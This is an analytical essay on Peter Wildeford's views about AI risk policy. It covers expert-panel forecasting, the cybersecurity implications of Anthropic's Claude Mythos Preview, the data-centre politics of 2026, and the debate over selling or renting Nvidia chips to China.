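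One option is to rely more on emergency response. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that uncertainty about AI risks calls for better-informed policymakers and a fast response (CNAS, 2025). This works for damage that people can contain, but it helps much less with an engineered virus or a stolen model, because nobody can take either one back. Standards against theft are the easiest to justify, since engineers have decades of experience in computer security, while standards to prevent loss of control would have to rely largely on forecasts.

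### Putting a number on a high-stakes question

For questions where accuracy matters most, Wildeford recruits a small panel of subject experts and forecasters. The experts break the question into reasons for and against, and the forecasters turn those reasons into a number. Each member first makes a forecast alone, which keeps the most senior person's number from becoming everyone's starting point. The group then discusses the differences, each member revises alone, and Wildeford takes a weighted average. He mentioned two established procedures of this kind, the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol.

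Suppose the question is whether an AI-assisted cyberattack will cut power to at least 100,000 American homes in the next year. With invented numbers, the panel might look like this:

| Member | Weight | First forecast | Revised forecast | Weight × revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | 0.2 | 20% | 12% | 2.4% |
| Grid operator | 0.2 | 12% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster A | 0.3 | 4% | 5% | 1.5% |
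| Forecaster B | 0.3 | 6% | 7% | 2.1% |
| **Panel** | **1.0** | | | **8.0%** |

The discussion lowers the simple average from 10.5% to 8.5%, and the weights lower the estimate by only another half a percentage point. If a $10 million safeguard would prevent a $200 million loss, it is worth buying whenever the chance of the attack is above 5%. Forecaster A would have rejected it at first, but after the discussion no forecaster's estimate is below 5%.

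Kraus worried that numbers like this give a false sense of confidence, and that forecasters drift towards questions that are easy to answer. Wildeford replied that a weather forecast with an 80% chance of rain still leaves 20 dry days in a hundred. That addresses the first worry if officials understand probabilities and can also see how much the panel disagreed, with estimates in the example ranging from 5% to 12%. He came closer to addressing the second in December, when he told Cognitive Revolution that putting a number on a well-defined question is a small part of forecasting. People also have to choose the right questions and change their decisions based on the answers.

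Wildeford gives 9/11 as an example of a forecasting question nobody asked. He thought officials should have estimated the chances of a deadly terrorist attack on US soil and of the attackers hijacking planes, then decided how much airline security to pay for. He acknowledged that several agencies each had some of the relevant information and failed to combine it, which a better forecast would not have fixed. Hijacking also seems the obvious question in hindsight, but in 2000 it was one of a great many possible threats, and no panel could have studied them all.

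Officials were right to ask whether Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but they wrongly concluded that he did, with far too much confidence. Wildeford's panel would help prevent such a mistake if its members had separate reasons for their views. If they all relied on the same faulty intelligence, averaging their views would repeat the error, as happened when he added up AI companies' revenue projections. Even an accurate probability that Iraq had the weapons would not have settled whether they justified a war.

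IAPS's submission has a smaller example of a claim being stated more confidently as it is repeated. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had written that its next model might well need stronger safeguards. IAPS cited both companies for the claim that models due later in 2025 would probably be able to guide novices through launching biological and chemical attacks. In the passages IAPS quoted, neither company said its models would be able to guide someone through an attack, which involves much more than making a pathogen.

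### On *The Daily Show*

Wildeford had an hour to qualify his claims with Kraus. The format was very different for his *Daily Show* segment with the comedian Ronny Chieng, which appeared online in early December 2025. In the comments on MartinBerlin's post, Wildeford explained that Chieng had "a bit of a script" and improvised a lot, while Wildeford had no script and had not seen Chieng's. They filmed many takes, so he could adapt as he went. He confirmed that one exchange, about not knowing that someone had been in a film, was unplanned.

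This was easier than a podcast in one respect, since he could improve his answers over repeated takes, which he had missed being able to do with Kraus. But he had less control over the result, because the programme could choose the funniest take and cut any qualification that slowed it down. Guy Raveh, a commenter, thought it worked because the segment mentioned "many real dangers" and was funny without making them look ridiculous. Most of the other comments were congratulations, so the thread is weak evidence of what ordinary viewers took from the segment.

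### Claude Mythos and cyber security

The threat of cyberattack, the first danger on Wildeford's list, became much more concrete ten months after he spoke to Kraus. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It also turned a set of flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, so they could find and fix weaknesses first.

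IAPS had proposed REACT for this kind of sudden threat. *A Model Too Powerful to Release* (Forrest, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an emergency meeting that included leaders of major banks, and that there was a separate call with technology leaders. Officials could evidently bring people together without a standing council, which weakens the case for creating one, but a meeting of executives can't replace specialists who have already worked out how to judge such a model.

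Wildeford discussed Mythos with Gus Docker in an episode that the Future of Life Institute Podcast (2026) published on 29 April. The chapter on Mythos's security implications runs for about 15 minutes, making it one of the longest in the episode, but the show notes don't summarise his argument. IAPS, which he had left by then, urged policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk that needed urgent action. Its *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* supports giving defenders access to powerful models in a way that favours them over attackers.

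A head start helps defenders only if they can act on it. *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an industry veteran's view that the real problem is fixing flaws rather than finding them. A team that can fix 20 flaws a week needs almost a year to fix a thousand, and attackers may have a similar model before then.

Restricting access can also worsen another risk Wildeford raised. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, and divert money from repairing vulnerable systems. Wildeford told Kraus that government must handle many risks at once, but he did not discuss what to do when reducing one increases another. In this case, paying for repairs is safer because it reduces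 the damage from an attack no matter who controls the best model.

### His forecast of AI politics in 2026

In December 2025 Labenz's co-host asked Wildeford what AI politics would look like at the end of 2026. He expected it to heat up before the midterm elections, with data centres as a main target. People were already blaming them for high electricity prices and water use, and he thought voters who felt powerless against OpenAI or Facebook could still do something about "that data center in your neighborhood". He also thought a popular AI agent that booked flights or ordered food could make the threat to jobs feel real. He didn't expect any "actual solutions" to pass, because midterm years tend to be acrimonious.

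Wildeford was right about data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 local measures in ten states in November, with voters siding against the data centres in almost all of them. The wider results also showed the local focus he predicted. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

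He was also broadly right about solutions, at least in Congress. Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely after the election, which implies that none had passed yet. This was easy to predict, though, because Congress seldom passes major technology laws. He also never said what would count as a solution. The local measures did pass, but they blocked construction, and he had hoped to turn anti-AI feeling towards something more productive.

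He didn't mention a security scare that did much to change minds in Washington. In Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, former White House adviser Dean Ball argues that policymakers were always going to demand action once AI's catastrophic risks became visible enough, and that denying the problem may no longer be a viable strategy. Ball cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said after Mythos that companies could not release models with such dangerous new abilities to the public as soon as they were ready.

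## Why Wildeford would rent AI chips to China but not sell them

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was the most powerful AI chip the government had ever approved for China under its export controls, the rules on what companies may sell to which countries. When Wildeford appeared on Cognitive Revolution about ten days later, Labenz introduced him as an opponent of such sales.

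The rules have changed several times since then. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The text in the Federal Register required an independent laboratory to test every shipment and applicants to list remote users in China and several other countries. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026), a think tank, estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. Sales seem to have fallen far short of that. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, then stopped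 shipping them. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is just under 100,000 chips.

In November BIS issued a rule on renting, which means selling access to chips in a data centre that someone else runs. The operator can later cut off that access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is about 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. On paper, Washington now allows some sales and restricts large-scale renting, nearly the opposite of what Wildeford recommended.

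### Would Nvidia's sales weaken Huawei?

Wildeford thought selling Nvidia's chips to China would not take business from Huawei, the Chinese company that makes the main rival chips, although supporters of the sales hope it will. In his view, they were mistaking China for an ordinary market. He said Huawei could supply only "1 to 4%" of Chinese demand, and the government would use laws and software requirements to make sure companies bought everything Huawei made. Nvidia would be a "useful idiot", supplying the rest and giving China's AI industry the chips it lacked. As Huawei's output grew, the government would push Nvidia out.

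The 1–4% figure probably describes China's AI chip output as a share of American production. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published earlier that month, gives the same range for that share. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* and Epoch AI also compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's. Huawei's share of sales within China is much larger, according to IDC data reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

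| Source | Comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IFP | Chinese AI chip output against US output | 1–4% in 2025, 1–2% in 2026 |
| McGuire | Huawei's computing power against Nvidia's, on generous assumptions | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | The same, if Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory | About 1% through 2028 |
| The Decoder | Huawei's share of AI cards shipped in China | About 20% in 2025 |

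Counting cards is crude because some are much more powerful than others, but adjusting for power might not lower Huawei's share. The best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy in 2025 had about a sixth of the H200's processing power, while Huawei's best had about three-quarters. Demand may also exceed sales, but 20% of sales would be 4% of demand only if Chinese companies wanted five times as many cards as they got.

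Wildeford's conclusion still holds after the correction. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 chips and domestic makers can produce 40. Nvidia can sell the other 60 without taking any sales from those makers, as long as the Chinese government gets companies to buy domestic chips first. Competition from Nvidia could still force Huawei to cut its prices and leave it less to invest, although the government could make up the difference with subsidies.

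There is good evidence that Beijing does guarantee demand. TrendForce describes a plan to spend about $294 billion on data centres over five years, with Chinese companies expected to supply at least 80% of the core technology. Chinese regulators had also banned imports of two weakened Nvidia chips before Wildeford spoke.

Wildeford was right that Nvidia would lose market share in China. TrendForce cites a forecast by the investment bank Bernstein that Nvidia's share would fall from about 40% to 8% in 2026, while Huawei's would pass 50%. In the spring, Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share at zero. But Wildeford had expected Beijing to welcome Nvidia until Huawei could replace it. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* notes that the Chinese government held back approval for H200s while Chinese companies still wanted American chips. McGuire thinks an earlier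 refusal by Beijing was a ploy to get better chips. Washington was also applying heavy pressure when Nvidia stopped its shipments in November, and its new chair cited "national security dynamics".

Wildeford said China had already pushed out Tesla, Apple and, he thought, Uber. These are weak precedents. Tesla sold more than half a million cars in China in 2025, though its rival BYD sold far more. Wong and Guo (2026), analysts at IDC, found that Huawei narrowly led Apple and vivo in China's smartphone market that year. Uber did leave, but it sold its business to a local rival after an expensive price war. The import bans on Nvidia's chips support his case much better.

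### What he fears China would do with the chips

Labenz's co-host suggested that the United States might use the chip contest to draw China into overspending on AI, much as it had pushed the Soviet Union into ruinous military spending, especially since China was already coping with a property crash. Wildeford called this a "galaxy brained take". He considers heavy spending on AI rational and thought China might be spending too little. If the United States only wanted China to waste money, he said, it could start a race to Mars.

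Wildeford's reply depends on his expectations for AI, but the co-host's plan has a problem regardless of them. An H200 gives a Chinese company more computing power for its money than a Huawei chip does, so selling H200s makes China's AI programme cheaper, and refusing to sell them would be a better way to make China overspend.

Labenz had a different complaint, that the reasons for the controls keep changing. He said supporters first wanted to keep chips from China's military, then to stop Chinese companies from building frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Lately they argued that America would at least have more AI agents. Labenz thought China already made enough chips for its drones and surveillance, and he asked what Wildeford actually feared.

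Wildeford said that once you hand over chips, "you can't really take them back". He expects AI to do the work of military analysts, strategists and perhaps commanders, and in a war over Taiwan he would want only the American side to have that AI. He thought it very difficult to supply China's companies without also supplying its armed forces, because they share technology. He compared chips to fighter jets and missiles, which the United States doesn't sell to China, and admitted that the comparison was deliberately inflammatory. Martin and Al-Waheidi (2026), in *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, report a similar concern from Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon.

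Wildeford explained what worries him, but not how to judge whether the controls are working. He named no result that would count as failure, such as a Chinese model matching the best American one by a certain date. Huawei's output also weakens the military argument. Huawei shipped about 812,000 cards in 2025, and if China's army can take what it needs first, the army can run many AI analysts without Nvidia's chips.

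Training a frontier model is harder with a limited supply of chips, because it takes huge numbers of them working together. Wildeford's case is therefore strongest if the controls keep China from building a good enough AI military strategist in the first place. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would shrink that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

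### Smuggling

Those estimates of the American lead depend on chips not reaching China illegally. Wildeford cited a report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, was using smuggled American chips. He thought China would be much further behind if the United States cracked down on smuggling as well as sales and gave the policy time to work. IAPS, where he then worked, also researches smuggling. Its *Interview on Compute Governance on The Dynamist* announces a podcast interview with two IAPS researchers, Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald, on smuggling and export controls.

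Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is 750,000 to a million chips, many times Nvidia's licensed sales in its third quarter.

Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China. That alone doesn't prove smuggling. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first sends them, so servers that travel through Malaysia appear as trade between the two only in China's figures. Many of the servers are also ordinary machines that anyone may sell. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues consider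 far too much for ordinary ones.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates of China's total compute, both equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, a chip similar to the H200. According to the article, the figure is reliable only to within a factor of ten, mainly because smuggling and remote access are hard to measure. But if Nanos and colleagues are even roughly right, a ban on sales without much stronger enforcement would achieve only part of what Wildeford wants.

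### How renting would work

Labenz also objected that the controls could deny ordinary Chinese people the benefits of AI agents. Wildeford agreed that this would be wrong. He calls himself a China hawk, but he said the United States must not try to make China poor, and that even the Chinese government should benefit from American AI. "Rent don't sell" was his favourite way to combine the controls with sharing AI's benefits.

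The co-host asked what difference it would make if ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, put chips in a Malaysian data centre run by the American company Oracle. Wildeford said that Oracle could switch the chips off if war broke out or someone misused them. He added that the Chinese military would avoid the data centre for fear of American spying, while ordinary companies would be happy to use it. Labenz liked the idea.

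But in the co-host's example, ByteDance had bought the chips. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, report that BIS confirmed in May that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies even outside China. Renting Oracle's chips was a separate matter, and the November rule now restricts that too.

Renting also depends on a trustworthy operator. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is under investigation on suspicion of diverting chips to China. Wildeford had an American operator in mind, which would be easier for the US government to control. Even an honest operator must know its customers, since the Chinese military could rent through a front company. *Nvidia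 touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) describes Nvidia's plan to make smaller cloud companies verify their users' identity and location.

Wildeford discussed export controls again with Docker in April 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's show notes list the topic without summarising his view.

### The case for selling

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, spoke on the same programme just before Wildeford and argued for selling China some chips. He wanted the United States to sell chips somewhat better than China's best, so that Chinese engineers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, since their improvements help American developers too. He called this one of many considerations, to be weighed against national security. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued on more commercial grounds that American companies competing abroad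 would help hold back Chinese rivals, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) agreed that sales can keep China reliant on American hardware, but warned that even moderately better chips would help Chinese companies compete with American AI and cloud companies. An opinion article in The Washington Times presents that fear of competition as grounds for suspicion, because some American AI companies lobby against the sales.

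Perry World House makes the best reply to Ball, arguing that China knows the United States could cut off its chip supply at any time and so will keep building up its own industry whatever the United States sells. This also counts against renting, because access that can be switched off gives China an even clearer reason not to become dependent. Still, Chinese companies rented a great deal of computing power while they could, and renting keeps their engineers working with Nvidia's software. Renting would preserve much of the advantage Ball wanted without handing over the chips.

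### The case against renting

People who want tighter controls object that renting chips gives China most of what it would get by buying them. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that remote access gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. The House has passed his bill to extend the controls to cloud computing.

The off switch can't disable a model that has already been trained and copied elsewhere. A Chinese company could spend three months training a model on rented machines in Malaysia and copy the finished weights to China. If war then broke out, Oracle could cut off the machines, but the Chinese military could run the model on Huawei chips. Wildeford opposes selling chips because nobody can take them back, but the same is true of a trained model. His point about American spying doesn't solve this, because a company can train a general-purpose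 model without doing any secret military work on the rented machines.

Renting is much safer when customers only run models, because they need computing power for each new task and cutting off their access stops them at once. Limiting the size of data centres is one way to separate running models from training them. The November threshold of about 760 H200s is less than 0.3% of the computing power McGuire attributes to Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that trains frontier models. A data centre below that threshold can still rent chips to Chinese companies for everyday services, so some of Wildeford's compromise remains.

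The rule has a gap, however, because Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. The US government could cut off access to these data centres more reliably than to ones in Malaysia, but a company could copy a trained model to China just as easily from either country.
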